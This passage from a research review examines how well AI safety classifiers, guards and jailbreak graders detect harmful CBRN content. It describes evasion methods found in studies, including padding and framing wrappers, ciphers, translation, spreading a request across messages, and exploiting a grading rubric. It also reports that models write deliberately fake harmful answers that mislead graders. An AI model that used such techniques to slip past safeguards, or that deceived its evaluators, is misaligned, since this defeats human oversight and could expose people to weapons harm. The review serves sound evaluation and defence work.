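WildGuard had the best accuracy of the four classifiers on the original responses, but once Eiras and colleagues added harmless text, it labelled all 100 responses harmless, missing every harmful one. ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful responses than it had originally when the harmless text came only after the response, but far more when the text came both before and after the response.

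Adding more harmless text can make a classifier miss more harmful content. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate doubled with the standard addition and reached 94% when Eiras and colleagues made the addition much longer. Harmless text dilutes the evidence of harm, so a classifier that relies on a general impression of the passage may judge mostly the padding.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the same HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models prompted to act as graders. Gao first measured how well the graders agreed with human labels on 596 responses, each labelled by the majority of three annotators. Gao then added four kinds of harmless wrapper, including educational and fictional frames, to the responses each grader had correctly flagged, without changing the harmful text.

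| Grader | Precision | Recall | Correctly flagged responses | Flipped by at least one wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | about 263 | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 175 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 47 | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 16 | 100% |

The prompted graders were usually right when they flagged a response, but even without wrappers they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. With wrappers, they also missed most of the harmful responses they had previously caught. If someone used the most effective wrapper on each response, and each grader still missed the responses it had missed without one, Phi-3.5-mini would catch about 28% of the harmful responses and the dedicated classifier would catch 94%.

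A flip counts against the grader only if the response is still harmful, so two annotators independently labelled 80 flipped responses. They agreed on 75, and after reviewing the other five, Gao concluded that all 80 were still harmful. In two of the five disputed cases, the wrapper had misled the human annotator in the same way as the grader. An attacker with access to the dedicated classifier's weights could also overcome its resistance, flipping 21 of 30 cases that it had confidently flagged.

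The HarmBench classifier's 3.4% is far below the 94% that Eiras and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Gao's wrappers add only a sentence or two, while those used by Eiras and colleagues could add many paragraphs. A classifier that handles short additions may still fail on long ones.

Gao's results probably exaggerate how weak prompted graders are in general. The three models Gao prompted are small and date from 2024, and two of the flip rates are based on 16 and 47 responses. Gao also didn't tune the grading prompt.

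A grader's prompt can greatly affect how easily added text changes its verdicts. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight graders on 600 responses with and without short additions. An addition that made harmful responses look like refusals flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. With a shorter prompt that told the model to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, it flipped 1.7%. The original prompt had already warned about refusals followed by harmful detail, but that warning wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

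Newer models varied widely in the same test. An educational frame flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "harmful" verdicts. The highest flip rate for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's policy-reading guard, was 1.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a grader, flipped on 0.4% of the disguised refusals. Zhou and colleagues compared these rates with a noise floor, which is how often a grader changes its verdict when it rereads identical text. The floor for gpt-oss-safeguard was 1.5%, so the additions had no detectable effect on its verdicts.

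Llama Guard 4's flips, by contrast, were almost completely repeatable. In 11.9% of cases, the guard labelled the framed response harmless in all three attempts. Running such a guard several times and taking a majority vote would therefore not help.

Some of the additions made a new claim, for example about why the content was being provided, and a critic could argue that such a claim legitimately changes a response's meaning. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at the additions that changed only the tone. These flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, a much smaller effect but still above the noise. Most of the danger seems to come from additions that give an apparently good reason for the content.

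None of these three studies gives a separate figure for CBRNE content. The nearest category in Zhou and colleagues' data is probably physical harm, where the disguised refusal flipped 29% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. It flipped none of the verdicts on the 17 malware responses. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into computer code. If so, verdicts on written laboratory instructions would be easier to flip than verdicts on code, but none of the studies tested this.

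Activation probes face a version of the same problem, because they have to combine scores from many tokens into one verdict. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, worked with Anthropic researchers on probes for CBRN content. Earlier probes, including Anthropic's, could give a high score because of a few technical terms. He and colleagues instead average the *K* highest-scoring windows of text:

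score = (1/*K*) Σ *z̄ₜ*, summed over the *K* highest windows.

They set *K* to 8, so a single suspicious phrase has less influence and a harmful verdict needs more evidence. With this and a related change to the training, the probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes at a false positive rate of 1%. But requiring more evidence may also give an attacker more room to dilute it. They acknowledge that someone could break up the harmful passages with harmless material, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe.

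### Encoding

Encoding replaces ordinary text with symbols that a reader has to convert back. He et al. also tested its effect on CBRN content, using a probe trained on ordinary text to score exchanges written in five ciphers, without retraining it. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%.

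At first the language model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC was about 60%. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to read them, and the same probe's AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on ordinary text. Once the model could recover the meaning, the probe could detect it in the model's activations.

When the model can't decode a question, the probe is nearly useless, but the model can't give a useful answer either. A separate, smaller guard model lacks this protection, because the chatbot it guards may be able to read a code that the guard can't. The gap could widen whenever a developer upgrades the chatbot and keeps the old guard.

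The 98.85% figure warrants some caution because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed guard has to work at a very low false positive rate. In the same paper, an earlier probe had an AUROC of 97.40% on ordinary text and still left room for the 36% improvement at a false positive rate of 1%. He and colleagues also used fairly small open models and fixed ciphers.

Tests of encoding are easy to misread if they contain only harmful prompts. If a guard flagged 95% of encoded harmful prompts and 93% of encoded harmless ones, it would be reacting to the encoding and barely distinguishing harmful content from harmless content. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies refusals by chatbots, therefore pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on neighbouring topics. It presents each prompt in plain text, in plain text with the usual decoding instructions, and in encoded form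 with those instructions. The middle version separates the effect of the instructions from the effect of the encoding, because the instructions alone can change the model's behaviour.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large Chinese test, found both kinds of error. It applied 21 transformations, including encoding, translation, fragmentation and role-play, to harmful queries, then used seven guard models to label the responses from four chatbots. Across about 35,000 responses, the guards' recall ranged from 23% to 64%.

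YuFeng-XGuard, which had the highest recall, wrongly flagged 12% of the safe responses, while WildGuard, which had the lowest, flagged 3%. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the safe responses but caught only 43% of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard can label a response "controversial", and its recall was 45% when that label counted as safe and 60% when it counted as harmful.

Unfamiliar presentation can make a classifier miss harmful text or flag safe text. Guards missed harmful responses most often under two transformations that hid content in the arrangement of the text. No guard caught more than about 26% of the harmful responses under either one, and the lowest recall was below 1%. With fragmented text, the guards had more trouble with false alarms. Under one method of splitting up the text, the median guard wrongly flagged 42% of safe responses.

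These recall figures are weaker evidence about weapons guards than their size suggests. The benchmark has no CBRNE category, and language models assigned most of its reference labels, with human experts checking samples. Its policy also treats a faithful translation of a harmful statement as harmful, even if the statement only glamorises smoking. A guard with a narrower policy would be marked wrong for allowing that translation, so some of the recorded misses reflect differences in policy.

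### Translation

Early studies of translation found large effects, but on chatbots' refusals rather than on safety classifiers. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, raised the bypass rate of one widely used model from under 1% to 79%. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as those in high-resource languages, even when users weren't attempting a jailbreak.

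The pattern is less uniform in newer work. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 model configurations and 10 languages, and 22 configurations were *more* vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The prompts with the largest language-specific gaps clustered in physical-harm categories such as theft and weapons, so an average across topics may not apply to CBRNE.

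Guards also cover more languages than they used to, but they aren't equally accurate in all of them. PolyGuard's developers report coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard's report 119, though much of the training data is machine-translated from English. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that a guard trained on 11 languages classified prompts with 87.3% accuracy in English and between 84.1% and 85.7% in Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada and Marathi. Its overall accuracy was 82.0%, so it must have done noticeably worse in some of the other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) also finds that guards perform better on English than on African languages.

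A more controlled experiment isolates the effect of language on current guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They translated only the user's request and left the action, the history and the correct label exactly as they were. As a placebo they changed nothing except the spacing. Subtracting the placebo's flips from the translation's flips leaves the effect of the language. (Their flip rate counts changes in both directions.)

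For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average effect rose from 1.5 percentage points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. The type of error varied with size. Nemotron Nano 9B's recall fell by 7.4 points in Amharic, while the larger Nemotron 3.5 30B kept its recall but wrongly blocked a share of harmless actions that was 5 points higher. Frontier models used as guards shifted by at most about one point.

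Some cases were far more extreme than the averages. Translating one instruction raised the share of related actions that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Many of the extra flips occurred where the agent's reasoning restated the request in English, so the guards may have been reacting to the mismatch between the two languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in the study, was perfectly consistent across languages, but it also gave identical verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether. Its consistency therefore doesn't show that it understood the requests, since its verdicts apparently didn't depend on them.

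Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it, at most 1.4 points above the placebo for the general-purpose guards. Pinneri and Louizos found a much larger effect, but they reworded the text that the guard had to judge and counted any change of verdict among several versions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the background to an unchanged action. A weapons classifier reading a translated question and answer is closer to Pinneri and Louizos's experiment, so its errors could be larger than those Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured.

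Developers can reduce the effect of language by balancing the training data. Anthropic translates its training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard built on similar principles, warns that if the foreign-language examples are mostly harmful, the guard may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's developers therefore included both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages.

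Very little evidence covers both language and CBRNE. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model family, reports that the model refused CBRNE requests less often in the one low-resource language tested. This test measured the model's own refusals and left out biological and nuclear weapons. None of these studies measures how translation changes a classifier's verdict on CBRNE content.

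### Fragments, long contexts and conversations

The last family leaves every piece of text readable and spreads the content out, so that no single piece looks harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues found two types of attack against Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, and both split the content up in this way. When someone scatters a harmful request through a long document, the chatbot has to reassemble it before answering, and traces of the assembled request often appear in the response. Cunningham and colleagues report that these traces tend to resemble ciphers their classifiers had already learned to block.

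The key for decoding a coded answer is in the prompt. An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the answer, so it has a chance of catching either kind of attack.

The CBRN red-teaming results are consistent with the idea that reading both halves of an exchange helps, but the numbers are small. Red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair of classifiers in about 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in about 226,000. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly a fifth of the time. The two systems also protected different chatbots, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The mechanism is probably a better reason than these counts to believe the idea.

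A person can spread a dangerous request across several messages as well as within one. They can ask for partial information, reframe the subject or request help with a problem that only makes sense in light of earlier messages. *UniGuard* (2026) accounts for this in its training data by instructing a model to write conversations in which not every turn is openly dangerous.

Guards differ greatly in how well they handle such conversations. On one set of human-written dialogues, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.7% for Qwen3Guard and 69.5% for the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, which has 1 billion parameters. The paper's own guard, trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 91.9%. The human-written dialogues weren't about CBRNE weapons.

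Giving a guard more of the conversation also creates more opportunities for false alarms. He et al. found that their CBRN probe did worse in professional dialogues full of technical terms. A long, legitimate discussion between experts can produce the same sustained pattern of activations as a conversation with someone planning an attack, and the probe has to classify at each token using only the text so far.

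## How reliable are the automated graders behind published attack success rates?

Rewording and added text can mislead a grader as easily as a guard, but a grader's mistakes also distort the published attack success rate. Gao's results suggest that this rate depends heavily on the choice of grader. Human annotators judged about 45% of the 596 responses harmful. Each grader's precision and recall imply that, on the same responses, the HarmBench classifier would have given an attack success rate of about 53%, Phi-3.5-mini 36%, Qwen2.5-7B 8% and Qwen2.5-3B 3%.

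The HarmBench classifier came closest, agreeing with the annotators on 90% of the responses, but its developers had assembled those responses to validate it. It did far worse on the output of newer models under attack.

### Near-chance accuracy on contested responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,642 newly collected human labels with the verdicts of four graders: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The labeled responses came from four open-weight models, tested with 100 HarmBench requests and five attack methods. The methods ranged from plainly repeating the request to automated searches that make thousands of attempts. People rated each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

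The study is about distribution shift, a mismatch between the text used to validate a grader and the text it later grades. Attack shift occurs because an attack can leave the response garbled or oddly worded. Model shift occurs because each chatbot has its own style, so a grader validated on one chatbot's responses may misgrade another's. Data shift occurs because some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence.

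Schwinn and colleagues balanced the data so that half the responses were harmful, which means that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Shift | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Five methods against Llama 3.1 8B | JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 48% to 64% |
| Model | Plain requests to two chatbots | The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on Gemma 27B |
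| Data | All 100 requests, or the 41 easiest to judge | The graders' average accuracy was 57% on all of them and 70% on the easiest |

They also plot accuracy by subject, including a chemical and biological category, but they don't give that category's figure in the text or discuss it.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that graders perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial tests. This conclusion applies only to responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because annotators saw no others. Most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget, but leaving them out makes every grader look worse. Suppose a grader marks 900 plain refusals, all correctly, and 100 contested responses, 55 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall but 55% on the contested responses alone.

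The selection also distorts the two error rates in opposite directions. StrongREJECT had already misclassified the harmless responses in the sample as harmful, so other graders probably misclassify them unusually often, and false positive rates measured on them are too high. Harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed never reached an annotator. If the other graders tend to miss the same ones, the measured false negative rates are too low. The study can therefore show that graders inflate attack success rates, but its data can't establish how often they miss harmful responses.

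The paper's summary of its labels lists 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages are probably swapped, since Schwinn and colleagues also say that the number of responses falls as the rating rises. If so, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless according to the human labels.

Part of the reason may be the attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Researchers usually count a request as broken if the grader flags *any* attempt. If a grader wrongly flags a share *F* of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* attempts is

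1 − (1 − *F*)ᴺ.

If *F* is only 0.1%, that probability is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99.99% after 10,000. Real errors aren't independent, but the risk still grows with the number of attempts. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, this attack had the highest success rate as normally reported but the lowest once they accounted for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

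Using a panel of four graders helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. With independent errors, a grader's accuracy wouldn't depend on whether the other three were wrong, but in one case it dropped to 17% when they all were. On some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### Correcting a reported rate

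A tester who has measured a grader's errors can correct for them. Let *r* be the reported success rate, *s* the true one, *P* the grader's precision and *R* its recall. The share of responses that are both flagged and harmful is *r* × *P*. It is also *s* × *R*, because the grader catches a share *R* of the harmful ones. Therefore

*s* = *r* × *P* / *R*.

In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Correcting for these errors lowers a reported attack success rate of 50% to about 43%. Qwen2.5-7B had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.174, so the same correction raises a reported rate of 10% to about 54%.

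Gao and Schwinn et al. both recommend a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by precision alone. This gives the share of responses that were both flagged and harmful, so it is a lower bound on the true rate. It works well enough for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 9.4% when the better estimate is 54%, and Gao acknowledges that it can't correct for low recall.

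Because precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, the formula above is only safe if the labelled sample has about the same proportion of them as the test. When the proportions differ, the tester can use recall and the false positive rate *F* instead:

*s* = (*r* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of 326 harmless responses, a false positive rate of 16%. The two corrections give similar results when the reported rate is near 53%, the rate the classifier would have reported on Gao's data, but very different results when it is lower.

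| Rate reported by the HarmBench classifier | Corrected with precision and recall | Corrected with recall and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 42% |
| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | −7% |

In the middle row, where only 5% of responses are harmful, the classifier's false alarms on the other 95% outnumber its correct flags, so its precision is about 24%, not 83.5%. The 17% estimate is wrong because it relies on the 83.5% figure. This error matters most for well-defended systems, since nearly all their responses are harmless.

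The negative rate in the last row is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimator goes below zero whenever the reported rate is lower than the false positive rate. Sampling error can cause this when the true rate is near zero, but a result as low as −7% more likely means that the false positive rate measured on the labelled sample doesn't apply to the new test.

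A corrected rate is also less certain than it looks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. If the grader has marked a very large number of responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[(1 − *s*)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*m₀* + *s*² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*m₁*] / (*R* − *F*)²,

where *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. Dividing by (*R* − *F*)² magnifies the uncertainty when a grader barely separates harmful responses from harmless ones. With Gao's labels, the HarmBench classifier's corrected 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 10%. Qwen2.5-7B's reported 10% becomes 55% under this method, with an interval of about 40% to 70%. More grading can't narrow either interval, but more human labels can.

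Lee and colleagues compared seven language-model graders with human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. None of the seven graders' corrected estimates had a lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On an easier task, one grader's corrected estimate did. A tester with a weak grader and a few hundred human labels may therefore do better to have people label a random sample and ignore the grader.

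Both corrections also fail if error rates differ between the labelled sample and the test, and Schwinn and colleagues found that error rates do vary across attacks and models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the consequences using answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. On the biology questions, one grader's *R* − *F* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, which is close to guessing, for another's. Reusing one model's error rates for both could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. Someone comparing the safeguards of two chatbots should therefore label a sample of responses from each, and preferably from each type of attack.

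### Compliance and correctness

Even a perfect correction for grader error only recovers what the human labels measure. Schwinn and colleagues' annotators rated whether the chatbot complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could count as harmful. Counting them as successes inflates CBRNE success rates especially, because one wrong step can ruin a chemical synthesis.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing graders significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Many jailbreaks were "empty", meaning that the chatbot stopped refusing but gave little useful content. The StrongREJECT grader therefore scores willingness and quality separately. According to the instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), it decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how convincing and how specific the response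 is from 1 to 5. When unsure, it has to give the higher rating. It also has to comment on any errors, but it doesn't score correctness separately, so a detailed but made-up response could score very well.

It is difficult to check whether answers about weapons are correct, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers. Jailbreaks overcame the refusals but reduced accuracy by as much as 92% on mathematics. Newer work suggests that this loss disappears as models become more capable, according to Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of frontier safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI. Testers therefore can't assume that jailbroken answers are either good or bad.

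Models sometimes give wrong answers deliberately. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and writing a fake answer that only sounded harmful. Many models wrote fake answers, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The researchers found no clear cause for the difference.

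In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told models to write such fakes and gave them to eight graders, including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and StrongREJECT. The fakes misled every grader to some degree, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attribute this to its labelling very little as harmful, which would also make it miss real attacks. The experiment shows that graders can mistake fakes for successful attacks, but because the models were told to write fakes, it doesn't show how often this inflates published results.

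Activation probes did better. Panfilov and colleagues trained them to detect dishonesty and checked them on mathematics problems, where they could verify which answers were deliberately wrong. The probes also classified the fake harmful answers as deceptive. They could help a developer test its own model, but an outside tester who sees only the text can't run them. They may also miss answers that are unintentionally wrong.

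The more direct remedy is to give the grader reference material to check answers against. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), Mei, Liu and colleagues compared chemical, biological and computing answers with reference knowledge from experts. Where no reference existed, they relied on a language model's own knowledge, and they acknowledge that the model could make errors. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) similarly gives its grader a reference answer along with the request and response. A correct answer might still get a low mark if it uses a different method from the reference.

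*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) sets the strictest standard of these papers, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the response is relevant, factually correct, in the right order and complete enough to use. The paper presents this as an addition to ordinary grading, because a confident but wrong weapons recipe still violates the chatbot developer's policy. The ordinary success rate measures how often the safeguard fails, while the stricter rate is closer to measuring how much an attacker gains.

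### Grading against a rubric

A rubric lists the information that a harmful answer to a particular question would contain, and the grader counts how many of those items are present. This makes it harder for confident but vague writing to pass as a successful attack.

Timm and colleagues wrote rubrics for 360 requests about CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks. For each request, they collected ten answers from an open-weight model whose refusals they had bypassed, extracted the key information and sorted it into harmful and harmless topics. Only the harmful topics count toward the rubric score, so harmless background doesn't raise it. Their grader, GPT-5.4-mini, gives each response three scores between 0 and 1. An attack counts as successful only if the response scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 for the rubric.

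The rubric comes from another model's answers, so it may give credit for that model's mistakes and omit correct methods missing from those answers. The grader checks whether information is present, and Timm and colleagues say they didn't directly assess accuracy.

They did measure how often the grader disagreed with people. Members of FAR.AI's red team, who weren't subject experts, labelled 600 responses for whether they gave specific, usable help with the request. These are the error rates after a second review:

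| Domain | Harmful responses missed | False negative rate (95% interval) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33% (23–46%) | 0% |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19% (10–33%) | 7.6% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 23% (13–37%) | 2.2% |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 27% (17–40%) | 1.2% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11% (5–24%) | 0% |
| All | 58 of 246 | 24% (19–29%) | 2.3% |

The grader makes far more misses than false alarms, which is expected because a response has to pass three thresholds. The intervals for the four weapons domains overlap a lot, so their ranking is uncertain.

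The second review probably makes the grader look slightly more accurate than it is. Reviewers relabelled only the 84 responses on which the grader and the original annotator disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and their labels matched the grader's on 18. Because they didn't recheck the 516 responses on which the two had agreed, the review could remove apparent grader errors but couldn't reveal cases where both were wrong.

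The 24% miss rate also can't simply be carried over to other tests. For the two chatbots that were easier to jailbreak, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. When a sample is selected by the grader's verdict, a better correction is

*s* = *r* × *P* + (1 − *r*) × *M*,

where *M* is the share of unflagged responses that are really harmful. In this sample *P* was 97% (188 of 194) and *M* was 28% (58 of 206). If the grader flagged half of all responses, it would miss about 23% of the harmful ones. If it flagged only a tenth of them and *M* stayed the same, it would miss about 72%.

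*M* would probably be lower for weaker attacks, because they produce fewer harmful responses for the grader to miss. Among 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks, so *M* was zero. A correction that is right for one chatbot could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Under the leaderboard's main measure, a jailbreak is universal if the grader records success on at least 75% of a domain's requests. If the grader missed a third of harmful biology answers at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and not count as universal. The leaderboard's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four latest models, and the grader's misses may be part of the reason.

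It is unlikely to be the whole reason. By the same arithmetic, a perfect explosives jailbreak would score only 73%, yet the search found universal jailbreaks for explosives in two models. So the misses must be unevenly spread, perhaps concentrated in marginal answers. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models. The similar rates for Grok (23%) and Gemini (25%) support this, but comparisons between domains are less reliable.

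### Stress-testing a grader before use

A grader that agrees with human labels on one set of responses may still misjudge slightly altered versions of them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking this, released by the research organisation RAND. A language model rewrites each response in several ways, another model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them. Some changes, such as new spacing, a paraphrase or a longer version, shouldn't affect the verdict. Another type reverses the correct verdict, to test whether the grader's verdict changes too.

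Dev and colleagues tested four graders (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on small samples from several benchmarks, including FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens national security and public safety. The table gives the average share of correct verdicts.

| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the grader rereads identical text) | 83% | 68% |
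| Layout only, in three versions | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% |
| Rewrite that reverses the correct verdict | 50% | 63% |

Dev and colleagues call the graders robust on these two benchmarks, but this is true mainly in comparison with a third, where the graders marked essays on a six-point scale and their average scores were between 37% and 53%. On FORTRESS, when a rewrite reversed the correct answer, the graders gave the new correct answer only half the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

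The samples are very small. FORTRESS contributed ten items, so one item moves a grader's score on most tests by ten percentage points. Graders also did better on paraphrased HarmBench responses than on unchanged ones, which is probably chance. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on FORTRESS and cost much less to run than the others, but ten items are too few to establish that it is the best grader. Dev and colleagues don't give separate results for CBRNE content, so anyone testing on weapons content would need to run the harness on CBRNE responses, with enough items to distinguish a real weakness from noise.

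## How well have deployed classifiers held up in red-team tests?

Anthropic has paid outsiders to try to defeat its CBRN classifiers and has published the results. These tests are more demanding than a fixed set of prompts because attackers can see what the system blocks and try something else. The results are also harder to interpret because they depend on who took part, what they were paid to find and how Anthropic graded their reports.

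### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran the first programme through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses. They invited 405 of 800 applicants based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. They estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Participants had to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten CBRN questions. An automated grader scored each answer against a rubric, and an answer passed if it got at least half the average score of a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

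None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, so by this criterion nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants did extract some harmful information, and nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report had more than five answers, and no participant had answers to more than six questions across all their reports.

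The ten questions varied a lot in difficulty. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest one, and more than 30 included an answer to the easiest. A jailbreak has to get answers to every question to count as universal, so one very hard question can decide the outcome. The same participants might have found a universal jailbreak if the set of questions had been different.

The grader also affected the scores. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading rubric, either by rewording questions until they sounded harmless or by getting very long answers that gained points through volume. They believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the rubric had trouble separating ordinary knowledge from actionable detail, which could make scores too high or too low.

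Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours of red teaming comes from the lower end of an estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs and calibrated them against the hours participants reported, which may have been too high.

A bigger limitation is that the classifiers were far too strict for real use, as they would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The bounty therefore showed that Anthropic could build very robust classifiers, but not that it could make them permissive enough for customers to tolerate.

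One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the classifier had flagged the harmful content, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, because the classifier worked correctly. Cunningham and colleagues later found in their own red teaming that bugs in the surrounding software also created effective jailbreaks.

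Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the red teamers' queries through different versions of the system to find out how much each safeguard contributed.

| System | Queries that obtained a passing answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

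The classifiers made a much bigger difference than safety training, at least on these queries. The 16% for a model that refuses nothing looks surprisingly low. Sharma and colleagues think red teamers changed the meaning of their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that the answers often no longer contained the harmful detail. If so, the classifiers blocked some queries and also made the ones that got past them less useful to an attacker.

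### A fixed set of attacks and a public challenge

The researchers then built a less strict system that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They tested it on attacks that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, including some designed to get past classifiers. Claude refused 14% of these attempts with safety training alone and more than 95% with the classifiers added. No single technique obtained answers to all ten test questions.

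Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. The remaining attacks were unusually effective, so the 14% doesn't describe how Claude handles a typical dangerous request. The 95% comes from attacks that the researchers assembled in advance, so it doesn't account for people who revise a failed prompt and try again.

Anthropic tested its classifiers in a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The other two got all eight answers, but without a single strategy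 general enough to count as a universal jailbreak.

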